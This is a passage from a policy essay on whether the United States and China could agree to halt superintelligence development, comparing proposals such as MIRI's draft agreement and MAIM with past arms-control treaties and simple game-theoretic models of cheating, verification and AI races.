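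Delaney puts the chance that MAIM works at about 25 percent, assuming that America leads and China threatens sabotage. This is the product of three of his own judgements: a 70 percent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60 percent chance that China would then delay American development by at least six months, and a 60 percent chance that America would back down. The estimate does not cover how long the restraint would last, which he thinks depends on verification.

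Two RAND proposals rely less on sabotage. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) proposes making the AI ecosystem more resilient, partly to avoid disrupting American progress. MAIM depends on leaving projects vulnerable, so governments could not fully pursue both MAIM and resilience. Resilience might well prevent a war, but it would not slow frontier AI development in the United States, and it would make a later agreement harder to uphold by force.

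### Who could stop the United States or China?

The Security Council could not authorise sanctions or force against the United States or China, because each is a permanent member with a veto. The Executive Council in MIRI's proposed agreement has the same weakness, since either government could veto a finding that it had broken the agreement. The earlier draft that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would let a majority of fifteen countries rule against either government, but some country would still have to enforce the ruling.

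In practice the other superpower would have to act. MIRI's draft allows this, because a member may take protective action first and let the council review it afterwards. That member could then veto a finding that it had abused this power. Scher and colleagues describe deterrence as core to the agreement. Between Washington and Beijing, their draft therefore works much like MAIM, with the important additions of a numerical limit, inspectors and a way to ask questions before attacking.

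Smaller countries have some economic power over both the United States and China. The Netherlands could stop ASML from servicing its machines in Chinese factories, and Taiwan could stop supplying American companies with chips. Either step would reduce the future supply of chips but leave existing data centres running, so neither could stop a breakout that took weeks. Taiwan would also risk its relations with the United States, the country it most relies on for protection.

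If an American company broke the rules against its government's wishes, officials could cut off its electricity and prosecute its executives, provided Congress had passed a law to enforce the agreement at home. If the government itself was running the project, China would have to choose between sanctions that would probably work too slowly and an attack on a country with nuclear weapons.

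## What earlier arms-control agreements show

States rarely agree to limit their weapons, even when an arms race leaves all of them poorer. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) attributes this to a trade-off between transparency and security. An agreement needs enough inspection to catch cheating, but inspectors who see that much may also learn secrets that would help their own government in a war. If no level of inspection satisfies both sides, they keep arming. Coe and Vaynman found this trade-off in three settings that account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over the past two centuries.

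The trade-off is worse when a banned technology resembles a civilian one, because inspectors have to look more closely. It is worse still when companies and armed forces use the technology widely, because close inspections then reveal more about their other activities.

### How much inspection an agreement needs

Coe and Vaynman describe a game in which one state may secretly arm while another watches it. In each period, arming costs *k* and succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, the watching state notices the attempt with probability τ. Let *G* be what the cheat gains by succeeding, compared with being caught and punished. Let *S* be the value that the agreement saves by avoiding an arms race or a war, which is the most the watching state can offer as a reward for compliance. Leaving out a discount for delay, the cheat has no reason to arm if:

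[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*

The left side is the reward the cheat can expect to lose, since the agreement ends if the arming succeeds or the watching state detects it. The right side is the expected gain from arming. Suppose, for example, that *S* is 10, *G* is 50 and *k* is 2. If arming has a 10 percent chance of success in each period, the watching state must detect at least 22 percent of failed attempts. At 20 percent, it must detect at least 75 percent. A weapon that a cheat can build quickly therefore needs much closer watching.

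States will also refuse inspections that reveal too much. Beyond a certain level of access, the inspecting state would gain more by exploiting what it had learned than by keeping the agreement, and the inspected state knows this.

Coe and Vaynman's model implies that an agreement would always be possible, no matter how tempting it was to cheat, if inspections revealed only whether a state was arming. This is a good argument for developing chips that can prove what they computed without exposing the data. But the model assumes that a state can arm only modestly before its rival reacts. That may not hold for AI, because a country that expelled inspectors could do a great deal of forbidden training within days.

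The naval treaties of Washington (1922) and London (1930) fit the theory well. They limited the size, guns and total tonnage of large warships, and they needed no inspectors because a battleship took years to build, usually in the open. The same governments discussed limits on aircraft and armies but agreed on none. A factory could switch from airliners to bombers, so only inspectors could have verified a limit on aircraft, and Britain did not want foreigners to see how low its stocks of war material had fallen. The naval limits lasted until the mid-1930s, when Japan and Germany abandoned them.

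Like a battleship, a large data centre is hard to hide from satellites. Research on algorithms is more like aircraft manufacturing, because the same staff and equipment can be used for permitted or forbidden purposes.

### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946, the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up under international control. The proposal grew out of a report by a State Department committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, whose advisers included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. The group had concluded that inspections alone would not work, and wanted a UN agency to own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant. The plants would be spread among countries so that no state would gain too much if the scheme collapsed.

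President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan, and Baruch made it tougher. He demanded swift punishment for violators and wanted no Security Council veto on atomic matters, though he left mining and refining to private companies. He opened his speech to the UN commission on 14 June with the words "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead" (Williams 2005). Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, with disarmament first. Countries would destroy all atomic bombs within three months of a treaty taking effect, keep the Security Council veto, and punish their own violators. In December ten countries voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto.

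Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, think the Baruch Plan faced so many obstacles that better diplomacy would probably not have saved it. One was that the Soviet Union would have had to reveal its uranium resources at the start, while the United States kept its bombs until later. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, objected that Moscow's only two bargaining advantages were the secrecy of its research and of its uranium, and that Washington wanted it to give up both before deciding whether to go ahead.

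An AI agreement could have a similar problem even if both countries declared their chips on the same day. American companies publicly disclose much of their computing power, while outsiders have only a rough idea of China's, so Washington would learn more from the exchange than Beijing would.

Neither government much wanted the Baruch Plan. Stalin was committed to building a bomb and opposed foreign inspectors on Soviet soil. Many American officials expected their monopoly to last for years. Leslie Groves, the general who had run the American bomb project, thought Soviet industry was too crude to copy the bomb soon. The Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. The number of nuclear weapons rose from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

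American officials who rely on a lead over China today could be making Groves's mistake. The parallel is imperfect because China already has models near the frontier, whereas the Soviet Union had no bomb in 1946. An equal bargain is therefore easier to design now, since both sides would give up the same thing.

Baruch's fight over the veto was probably a waste of effort. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann pointed out that if a great power broke the agreement, the others could act without the Security Council's permission. The same argument applies to the vetoes in MIRI's draft.

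Zaidi and Dafoe find the episode somewhat encouraging. A frightening new technology and a recent war helped turn a scheme that would normally have seemed naive into official American policy within a year of Hiroshima. But they also warn against reading too much into a single case. Still, MIRI hopes a crisis could create the political will for a halt, and it is hard to imagine a clearer warning than the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

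### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Los Alamos National Laboratory considers today's nuclear safeguards a legacy of the Baruch Plan. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 was much less ambitious than that plan. It let the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China keep their nuclear weapons in return for a promise to negotiate disarmament. Other members gave up the right to build them and gained access to civilian nuclear technology.

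The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks compliance by measuring the nuclear material that governments declare, sealing containers and installing cameras. Inspectors need this access because the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. Governments tolerate them because nuclear plants are few and largely separate from the rest of the economy and the armed forces, so inspectors learn little about a country's conventional weapons.

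At first, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency concentrated on declared sites. Iraq exploited this in the 1980s by running a secret weapons programme while inspectors checked its declared material, and the world learned how far it had got only after the Gulf War of 1991. The agency responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, which is voluntary and makes it easier to investigate undeclared sites. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds no known major failure where the stronger system has applied, which is encouraging, though some failures may remain secret.

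The United States and the UN then spent twelve years trying to confirm that Iraq had disarmed. Coe and Vaynman say that Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors because it feared for the regime's survival. Washington was trying to overthrow Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams. Inspectors wanted access to his palaces and to the office that both hid his weapons programmes and ran his personal security. American officials took his refusals as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

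The same misreading could happen with AI. A government that keeps inspectors out of a military data centre may be hiding a training run or its war plans, and other governments can't tell which from the refusal alone. MIRI's draft would let a member attack on the basis of suspicion.

Inspections worked in North Korea, but enforcement failed. In 1992, inspectors found that the country's plutonium did not match its declaration. North Korea refused to let them into two suspect sites, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

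The 2015 Iran nuclear deal limited uranium enrichment and gave inspectors close access to civilian plants, but not routine access to military bases. Critics called this a loophole. Coe and Vaynman reply that Iran could not safely have accepted more, because inspectors at those bases might have identified targets for a later attack. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran later enriched uranium well beyond the deal's limits. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA, which could no longer account for Iran's most highly enriched uranium. Bombing may delay a programme but also leave inspectors unable to monitor it, and any plan to strike data centres should take that risk into account.

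President Kennedy warned in 1963 that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but nine have them today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty probably deserves some of the credit, along with American security guarantees and the expense of building a bomb. The treaty mainly restricts countries that did not already have nuclear weapons, however. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron 2020) argues that Washington and Moscow used arms control partly to protect their joint dominance. MIRI's draft agreement would also put two great powers in charge, but it would stop their own frontier AI development, whereas the Non-Proliferation Treaty never stopped its five nuclear powers from developing weapons.

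### Germs and poison gas

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans a whole class of weapons and has no inspectors. A member that suspects cheating can complain to the Security Council, where the accused may have a veto. The Soviet Union joined and then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme, partly inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The West learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist, defected in 1989. President Yeltsin of Russia admitted the programme's existence in 1992.

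The Soviet biological weapons programme Biopreparat suggests that whistleblowers may not expose a secret AI project. By common estimates it employed 30,000 people or more, yet some fifteen years passed before Pasechnik came forward. If each employee had had a 1 percent chance of reporting the programme in a given year, about 300 would have done so annually. People in a police state evidently speak up far less often than that, or cannot reach anyone who would listen.

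Negotiators later tried to add inspections to the convention. The United States rejected their draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would endanger commercial secrets and defensive research without reliably catching violators. Both objections have some merit. The equipment that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon, and a small laboratory is easy to hide.

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 also covers materials with civilian uses, but its checks are much stronger. Its inspectors visit ordinary chemical plants, and by 2023 its members had destroyed every stockpile they had declared, about 72,000 tonnes. Chemical companies pressed for rules that protected their trade secrets, and the convention lets a site cover sensitive equipment during a visit. Agreement was easier because chemical weapons played only a small part in most armies' plans. Governments gave up little,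 and inspections of civilian plants were unlikely to reveal their war plans.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the governing council votes to stop it. MIRI's draft requires consensus for an inspection to go ahead, so the convention's rule would be better at exposing violations by a great power. But a right to inspect is of little use if governments are too cautious to use it, and no member of the convention has ever requested a challenge inspection, perhaps because a search that finds nothing would embarrass the accuser.

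Syria shows the limits of checks under the Chemical Weapons Convention. It joined the convention in 2013 under threat of American attack and surrendered about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but UN-backed investigators found that its forces used the nerve agent sarin again in 2017.

### Missiles and satellites

The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but succeeded in 1972 with the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). Coe and Vaynman attribute the later success to better spy satellites, which could count missile silos without anyone's permission. Soviet missiles had also become easier to distinguish from space rockets. But the agreement limited launchers, not warheads, so both countries fitted several warheads to each missile. A cap on training compute has the same weakness, since developers can respond with better algorithms.

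The talks also produced a treaty limiting missile defences. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) uses this treaty to show that governments can pursue disarmament, stability and advantage in a single agreement. Supporters of an AI agreement might likewise disagree about its purpose. But a treaty meant to preserve an American advantage would not appeal to China unless China gained something comparable.

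The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Many travelled on mobile launchers that satellites could miss, so the parties needed inspectors. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually concluded that they could not accept the proposal either, because Soviet inspectors might learn about American stealth technology and radar.

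In the second round, the Americans asked for close monitoring of just one missile factory. They designed a sensor that could tell whether a departing missile was the banned type without revealing the details of permitted ones. Soviet leaders decided that their generals were resisting inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. The two countries later destroyed 2,692 missiles.

Inspections of missiles leaving factories are the best precedent for AI inspections that would reveal only whether a training run had broken the rules. But a permitted missile stays permitted after it leaves the factory, while a chip can start forbidden work a second after passing a check, so AI inspectors would need to monitor chips continuously.

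The INF inspections ended in 2001, as planned. Russia later tested a banned cruise missile. The United States publicly accused it in 2014, years after the first tests, and left the treaty in 2019. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, argues that Washington is typically slow to act on violations because it wants to protect the arms-control process. The Russian missile supports this view, but the invasion of Iraq is a large exception. Delay would be especially dangerous in an AI agreement, because a violator with plenty of chips might need only weeks to do what the agreement was meant to prevent.

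Talks on weapons that attack satellites failed three times between 1978 and 1989. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, so a ban would have required close inspection. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that such inspection could expose sensitive information about American spacecraft. AI could pose an even harder problem, because the same model may be used both to write business software and to plan cyberattacks.

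### Clubs of suppliers

Export-control groups avoid many of these problems because their members do not have to inspect a rival. From 1949, the United States and its allies used the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to keep militarily useful technology from the Soviet bloc and China. CoCom had no treaty, but its members agreed on lists of controlled goods, and any member could block another's request to export a listed item.

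American aid and fear of the Soviet Union held CoCom together. Under a 1951 law, the United States could cut off aid to countries that sold strategic goods to the communist bloc. Even so, the allies disagreed about China. CoCom at first restricted trade with China more tightly than trade with the Soviet Union, but Britain wanted more trade with China and abandoned the stricter limits in 1957.

The most famous violation of CoCom's export controls involved two companies in allied countries. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine of Japan sold the Soviet Union advanced machine tools for shaping submarine propellers, and Kongsberg of Norway supplied the computer controls. The sellers described the goods as simpler models that they could legally export. After a Japanese businessman exposed the deal, American officials blamed it for quieter Soviet submarines, and Congress barred Toshiba Machine's products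 from the United States for three years. AI chips are easier to smuggle than machine tools weighing many tonnes, though a buyer needs far more of them.

CoCom's members dissolved it in 1994, after the Cold War ended. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, has 42 members, including Russia but not China. They agree on a common control list, but each decides what to license, and none can veto another's sale. Changes to the list need consensus, which has become very hard to reach since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. That is one reason the United States now coordinates chip controls directly with Japan and the Netherlands.

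CoCom probably helped keep Soviet computing behind, although central planning also did a good deal of harm. CoCom was a tool for keeping a lead, since it never limited what its members could build.

| Agreement | What it restricted | Easy to tell from civilian goods? | Checks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naval treaties, 1922 and 1930 | Large warships | Yes | Spies and press reports | Lasted until the mid-1930s |
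| CoCom, 1949 to 1994 | Sales to communist states | Often not | National licensing | Slowed sales, with serious leaks |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | National nuclear weapons | No | UN ownership of dangerous plants | Never adopted |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Nuclear weapons in new countries | No | Inspectors, with wider access since 1997 | Nine nuclear-armed states today |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | All biological weapons | No | None | Large secret Soviet programme |
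| SALT I, 1972 | Long-range missile launchers | Mostly | Satellites | Launcher limits, but more warheads |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Intermediate-range land missiles | Yes | Inspectors until 2001 | 2,692 missiles destroyed, ended in 2019 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | All chemical weapons | No | Inspectors at industrial plants | Declared stocks destroyed, some cheating |
| Wassenaar Arrangement, 1996 | Arms and dual-use exports | Often not | National licensing | Common lists, little power over members |

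### The case for the nuclear comparison

Baker, later the first author of RAND's study of AI verification, argues that the history of nuclear inspections should make people more hopeful about verifying AI agreements. He considers only training that uses thousands of specialised chips and assumes that engineers can build secure checks into the hardware. Under those conditions, he thinks the main foreseeable obstacles would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors overcame.

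Secrecy is one of those obstacles, but nearly all countries have disclosed where their civilian nuclear plants are, so they might also be willing to disclose their data centres. Cost is another, but Baker's rough calculations suggest that inspecting data centres would cost about as much as nuclear inspections or less. He also notes that every strong nuclear inspection system grew out of a weaker one. International inspectors covered research reactors before they covered all of a country's nuclear plants, and the superpowers inspected intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. Baker therefore recommends starting with a limited AI inspection system whose gaps governments could close quickly if they later chose to.

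The supply of chips strengthens his case. Many countries have uranium, but very few companies can make advanced AI chips, and a country without a chip industry would find it harder to build one than to open a uranium mine. Zaidi and Dafoe add that the great powers of 1946 had less in common and knew less about each other than today's great powers do.

The slow growth of nuclear inspections is a reason for doubt, however. The Additional Protocol came six years after Iraq's programme was exposed. If algorithms improved threefold every year, an AI developer would need 729 times less compute for the same result after a delay that long. Nuclear inspectors never had to adapt nearly that fast. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil et al., 2024) reviews nuclear, chemical, biological and export-control agreements and concludes, among other lessons, that an AI agreement must be able to adapt to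 rapid technical change.

### The case against it

Critics say the nuclear comparison makes AI look easier to control than it is. Governments built the first atomic bombs, and the economic value of nuclear energy was still uncertain in 1946. Private companies build AI and already sell it around the world. Zaidi and Dafoe, who think the comparison is useful, list this difference among its main weaknesses. A limit on AI would hurt existing businesses and their customers, and both would lobby against it.

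Stealing nuclear material also doesn't create more of it, and a missing kilogram of plutonium shows up in the owner's accounts. A thief can copy an AI model and leave the original in place, so nothing is missing. Bomb-making knowledge spreads too. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands to Pakistan, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. But each buyer still needed years of industrial work to use it, whereas someone with stolen model weights and enough chips could run the model the same day.

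Algorithmic progress would make AI agreements harder to verify over time, compared with nuclear ones. For decades, the IAEA has treated 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a first bomb. If that amount shrank as fast as the compute needed for a given AI model, it would fall to about 100 grams in four years, and inspectors would have to look for ever smaller thefts with the same instruments.

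Additional nuclear weapons add little once a country can retaliate after any attack. The superpowers could therefore tolerate some uncertainty about each other's arsenals, because ten hidden missiles would have changed little. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI stops being useful. An agreement to prevent superintelligence would also set a limit of zero, and Coe and Vaynman note that for nuclear weapons, a limit of zero needs more monitoring than a limit of a hundred, since one secret bomb matters more when nobody else has any.

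*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that experts can check independently. No comparable method can establish in advance that an AI system will cause harm, and methods for reading a model's inner workings are still immature. MIRI would answer that its inspectors would count chips and operations, which are physical. That answer works only as long as those counts remain a good guide to how dangerous an AI system is.

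People also disagree about whether the danger exists. Hiroshima showed that an atomic bomb could destroy a city, while the argument for extinction from superintelligence rests largely on reasoning about systems that nobody has built. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth argue that arms control depends on whether states want it and whether it is feasible. They think a ban on all military AI is probably infeasible, but limits on particular uses may be possible. A ban on superintelligence would be narrower than a ban on all military AI but more demanding, because it would also restrict civilian research.

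The nuclear comparison seems soundest for chips and large data centres, which are physical, expensive and hard to make. It is much weaker for research. A ban on publishing or testing better algorithms is more like the Biological Weapons Convention, whose members had to trust that small civilian laboratories were not doing forbidden work. The AI ban would have one advantage, because a secret AI laboratory can't make its own chips the way a secret Soviet laboratory could grow its own anthrax. If inspectors keep hidden stocks of chips small enough, the laboratory's discoveries will be hard to use at a dangerous scale.

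## Why China and other states might refuse or cheat

How closely inspectors need to watch a country depends on how much its government would gain by cheating. A small model with invented numbers illustrates this. Let *p* be the chance that inspectors or spies catch a secret project, *C* what the government loses if they do, and *G* what it gains if they don't. The government has no reason to cheat if:

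*p* × *C* ≥ (1 − *p*) × *G*

Suppose *G* is 10 and *C* is 5. Then *p* must be at least 10 ÷ (10 + 5), or two thirds.

That assumes the government could control what it built. Suppose its leaders instead believe the project has a 20 percent chance of ending in loss of control, an outcome they value at −20. Success is still worth 10, so *G* falls to 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4, and *p* needs to be only four ninths.

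| Leaders' estimate of the chance of losing control | *G* | Chance of detection needed to deter them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 67% |
| 10% | 7 | 58% |
| 20% | 4 | 44% |
| 30% | 1 | 17% |
| One third | 0 | 0 |

In this model, beliefs about danger matter as much as inspection. If leaders who see no danger became convinced that the risk is 20 percent, the required *p* would fall as much as if the penalty rose from 5 to 12.5. Leaders who put the risk at a third or more would not want to cheat even if there were no inspectors. But only the leaders' own estimate counts, so if their scientists assure them that the control problem is solved, the required *p* returns to its value in the top row.

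Suspicion makes cheating more attractive. If Chinese leaders think there is a 30 percent chance that America is secretly building a superintelligence, and an American one would mean a loss of 10 for China, then China already has an expected loss of 3 if it keeps the agreement. If a secret Chinese project would prevent that loss, *G* rises from 4 to 7 and the required *p* from 44 to 58 percent. Inspecting American data centres therefore also helps to reduce China's incentive to cheat, by easing that suspicion.

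The penalty also differs by country. With *G* at 4, a 17 percent chance of detection would deter a small state that stood to lose 20. Deterring a superpower that would lose only 1, because hardly anyone could punish it, would take an 80 percent chance.

Some cheating could happen without Beijing's knowledge, a possibility the model leaves out because it treats a government as one person. Local officials in China have strong reasons to protect companies that bring growth and prestige. During the campaign against air pollution that began in 2013, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors until Beijing sent its own inspection teams. An AI agreement might need similar teams, and Beijing would have its own reasons to want them.

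### Cutting corners in a race

If states refuse an agreement, they may keep racing. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how a race affects safety. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

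Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. When *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose none of *n* teams knows any team's capability, including its own, and all have safety level *s*. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. But the team also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and loss balance when *s* = μ/(*en*), so every team chooses that level of safety, or total safety if the formula gives more than 1. With two teams and both μ and *e* equal to 1, the chance of disaster is one half.

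The paper also gives formulas for teams that know more. The table applies them with μ at 1.

| Chance of disaster | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

The race is more dangerous when teams are more hostile to each other and, in most cases, when there are more of them. Surprisingly, it is also more dangerous when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak takes risks to compensate, and a leader that sees a rival close behind drops its precautions to stay in front.

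MIRI's six-stage plan would have the two governments disclose their most consequential AI systems to each other before any limit on training applied. This could backfire, because in Armstrong and colleagues' model, disclosure without limits can make a race worse. However, the model doesn't include agreements. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that rivals who build trust could agree to take more precautions than they otherwise would in a race, and each would need some information about the other to check that it was complying.

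### What Beijing says

China's official position is that AI should develop quickly, stay under human control and not belong to any one country. Its global governance plan of July 2025, reproduced in Digital Watch's *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, promises to support computing infrastructure in poorer countries and calls for an international open-source community.

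In his speech to the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, Xi (2026) said that AI must always be under human control and that governments should "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". But he proposed no limit on training, and he wanted AI to advance "with both speed and stability". He also encouraged open source and opposed "overstretching the national security concept", a longstanding complaint of Beijing's about American restrictions.

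Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies writes in DigiChina's *Forum* that this was Xi's first known mention of losing control of AI in particular. She is not sure that the remark reflects concern about alignment, because "control" in Chinese policy can also mean political control or a preference for domestic technology. In the same collection, Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group sees a subtle but meaningful shift towards safety as Chinese models approach the frontier, but adds that China still imposes only modest requirements on the models themselves.

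In an essay on 13 September 2026, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned that hostile forces could use AI to threaten "our political, institutional, and ideological security", according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). A government that fears foreign AI has reason to want limits on American models, but also to build equally strong ones.

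The next day a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, responded to Amodei's essay, which had called for a slowdown and said that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the world. Guo said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance. He plainly rejected Amodei's account of China, but the words KPBS quotes don't rule out a slowdown on other terms.

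Yuyuantantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, had called on 30 August for Washington to show that American developers are held to the same standards on safety, disclosure and auditing before serious talks could begin, according to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026). The government can use such accounts to float a position and later drop it.

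Beijing's investments are harder to reconcile with a halt than its speeches are. It is paying to expand domestic chip production, and Xi's support for open source encourages companies to publish model weights, which no government can recall. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, writing for DigiChina, sees open models as a rare chance for China to make other countries dependent on its technology. She also expects stricter testing before release. Media reports suggest that Beijing may restrict foreign access to some Chinese models, though it is unclear whether the reason is safety or fear of leaking know-how.

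### Is China racing for superintelligence?

The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) calls the idea of an escalating race to AGI misleading, because China's strategy puts long-term development first. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* similarly finds that Chinese developers compete mostly on efficiency, adoption and physical products such as robots and cars. It names DeepSeek's founder and Alibaba's chief executive as exceptions who talk about AGI.

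Chinese policy documents are ambiguous about AGI. Lu Chuanying of Tongji University writes in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) that China's strategic documents do not explicitly use the concept. Yet the Five-Year Plan of March 2026 includes an instruction to "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence", as translated in Qian's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*. The Chinese term can also mean general-purpose AI, but Qian argues that it must mean AGI here because the plan lists general-purpose models separately. That seems the better reading, though the plan's executive summary does not mention AGI.

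Qian describes Beijing as "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled". Many leading Chinese scientists believe that human-level AI will need robots that learn by acting in the physical world, which would take much longer than having software improve software. But Chinese companies may be pursuing the faster, software-only route without giving it a name. A state-backed institute in Shanghai claimed in September 2025 that its system had discovered more than 100 new neural-network designs in two days. In February 2026 the AI company MiniMax claimed that AI was generating 80 percent of its new code. Both have an incentive to report impressive numbers, as do the American companies that make similar claims.

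CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) concludes that AGI is rising among Beijing's priorities but does not guide China's AI community as it does Silicon Valley's. This conclusion fits the evidence best. China wants very capable AI, but there is little sign that its leaders have organised the country to reach superintelligence first.

If so, *G* is smaller for China than many Americans assume. But Beijing would still have to give up a lot under MIRI's draft agreement. Training Meituan's LongCat 2.0 took about ten times as much compute as the draft would allow. Even if China only wanted better factories and apps, it would have to stop training models like that one. It would lose much less under a higher cap that affected only the frontier, but that cap would also allow more dangerous training.

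### The fear of being frozen in second place

A country that is behind may see a halt as a way to keep it behind. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by VOA after the September 2026 summit, said America is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. He thinks this complicates any talks on cooperation.

Whether the country in second place should refuse depends on its odds. Suppose that winning the race is worth 10 to a country, losing it costs 10, and a lasting halt is worth 0. Suppose also that whoever builds superintelligence has a 20 percent chance of losing control, which costs every country 20. A country with a chance *w* of winning can then expect this from racing:

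0.8 × [10*w* − 10(1 − *w*)] − 0.2 × 20 = 16*w* − 12

Under the payoffs assumed here, a country should prefer a halt unless its chance of winning the race is above 75 percent. In January 2026 Alibaba's top AI scientist gave a Chinese company at most a 20 percent chance of leading the world within five years. If China's chance of winning were 20 percent and the United States' were 80 percent, racing would be worth −8.8 to China and +0.8 to the United States, compared with 0 for a halt. China would then accept a halt and the United States would refuse. But both governments may be confident of winning. If each put its own chance at 80 percent, both would refuse, even though at least one of them would be wrong.

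China could more reasonably object that a halt might not last. Suppose America has 14 million H100-equivalents, five times China's 2.8 million. If the agreement collapsed and each country could use all its chips together at half their peak speed, America could complete a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 1.7 days and China in 8.3, a difference that would hardly matter. A run of 10²⁹ FLOP would take America about five and a half months and China about two years and three months. If superintelligence takes that much computation, China would be accepting a large disadvantage in any later race by agreeing to a halt.

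Negotiators could reduce that disadvantage by capping both countries' chip stocks at the same level, or by letting China's stock grow until it matched America's. It would be hard to win support for either in Washington. A fixed ratio in America's favour might be easier to agree on, but a naval precedent is discouraging. In 1922 Japan accepted a limit of three tons of battleships for every five allowed to Britain or America, and resentment of that ratio helped drive it out of the naval treaties in the 1930s.

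### Spies and soldiers

In September 2026 the FBI and two other American security agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to copy American models through distillation. Days later, Chen wrote that foreign spy agencies were using AI to harvest China's national data and trade secrets. Under an agreement, each government would have to admit inspectors from a country it had just accused of theft. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, told VOA that even a channel for reporting AI incidents will last only if the two sides can protect sensitive information.

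China has accepted some foreign inspection before. In the 1980s it agreed to let the IAEA inspect civilian nuclear plants that China selected, although the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not require this of nuclear-armed states. Inspections of AI could similarly start with commercial data centres, but they would be much less useful if a government could move forbidden work to a military site that inspectors may not enter.

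The armed forces also have their own reasons to want better AI. Qi Haotian, writing in the collection by Xiao and colleagues, says that neither country is likely to make concessions over military AI on its own initiative, and calls the contest zero-sum. He notes that Xi wants to modernise the Chinese military by 2035 and has repeatedly urged it to adopt AI faster. In June 2026 China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, called the military use of AI an irreversible trend, according to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026).

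A ban on superintelligence would still allow most military uses of AI. An army can use AI to steer drones, plan supply routes or sort intelligence reports without a system that outperforms humans at everything. MIRI's draft agreement allows specialised systems, though someone would have to decide whether a powerful command system was specialised enough.

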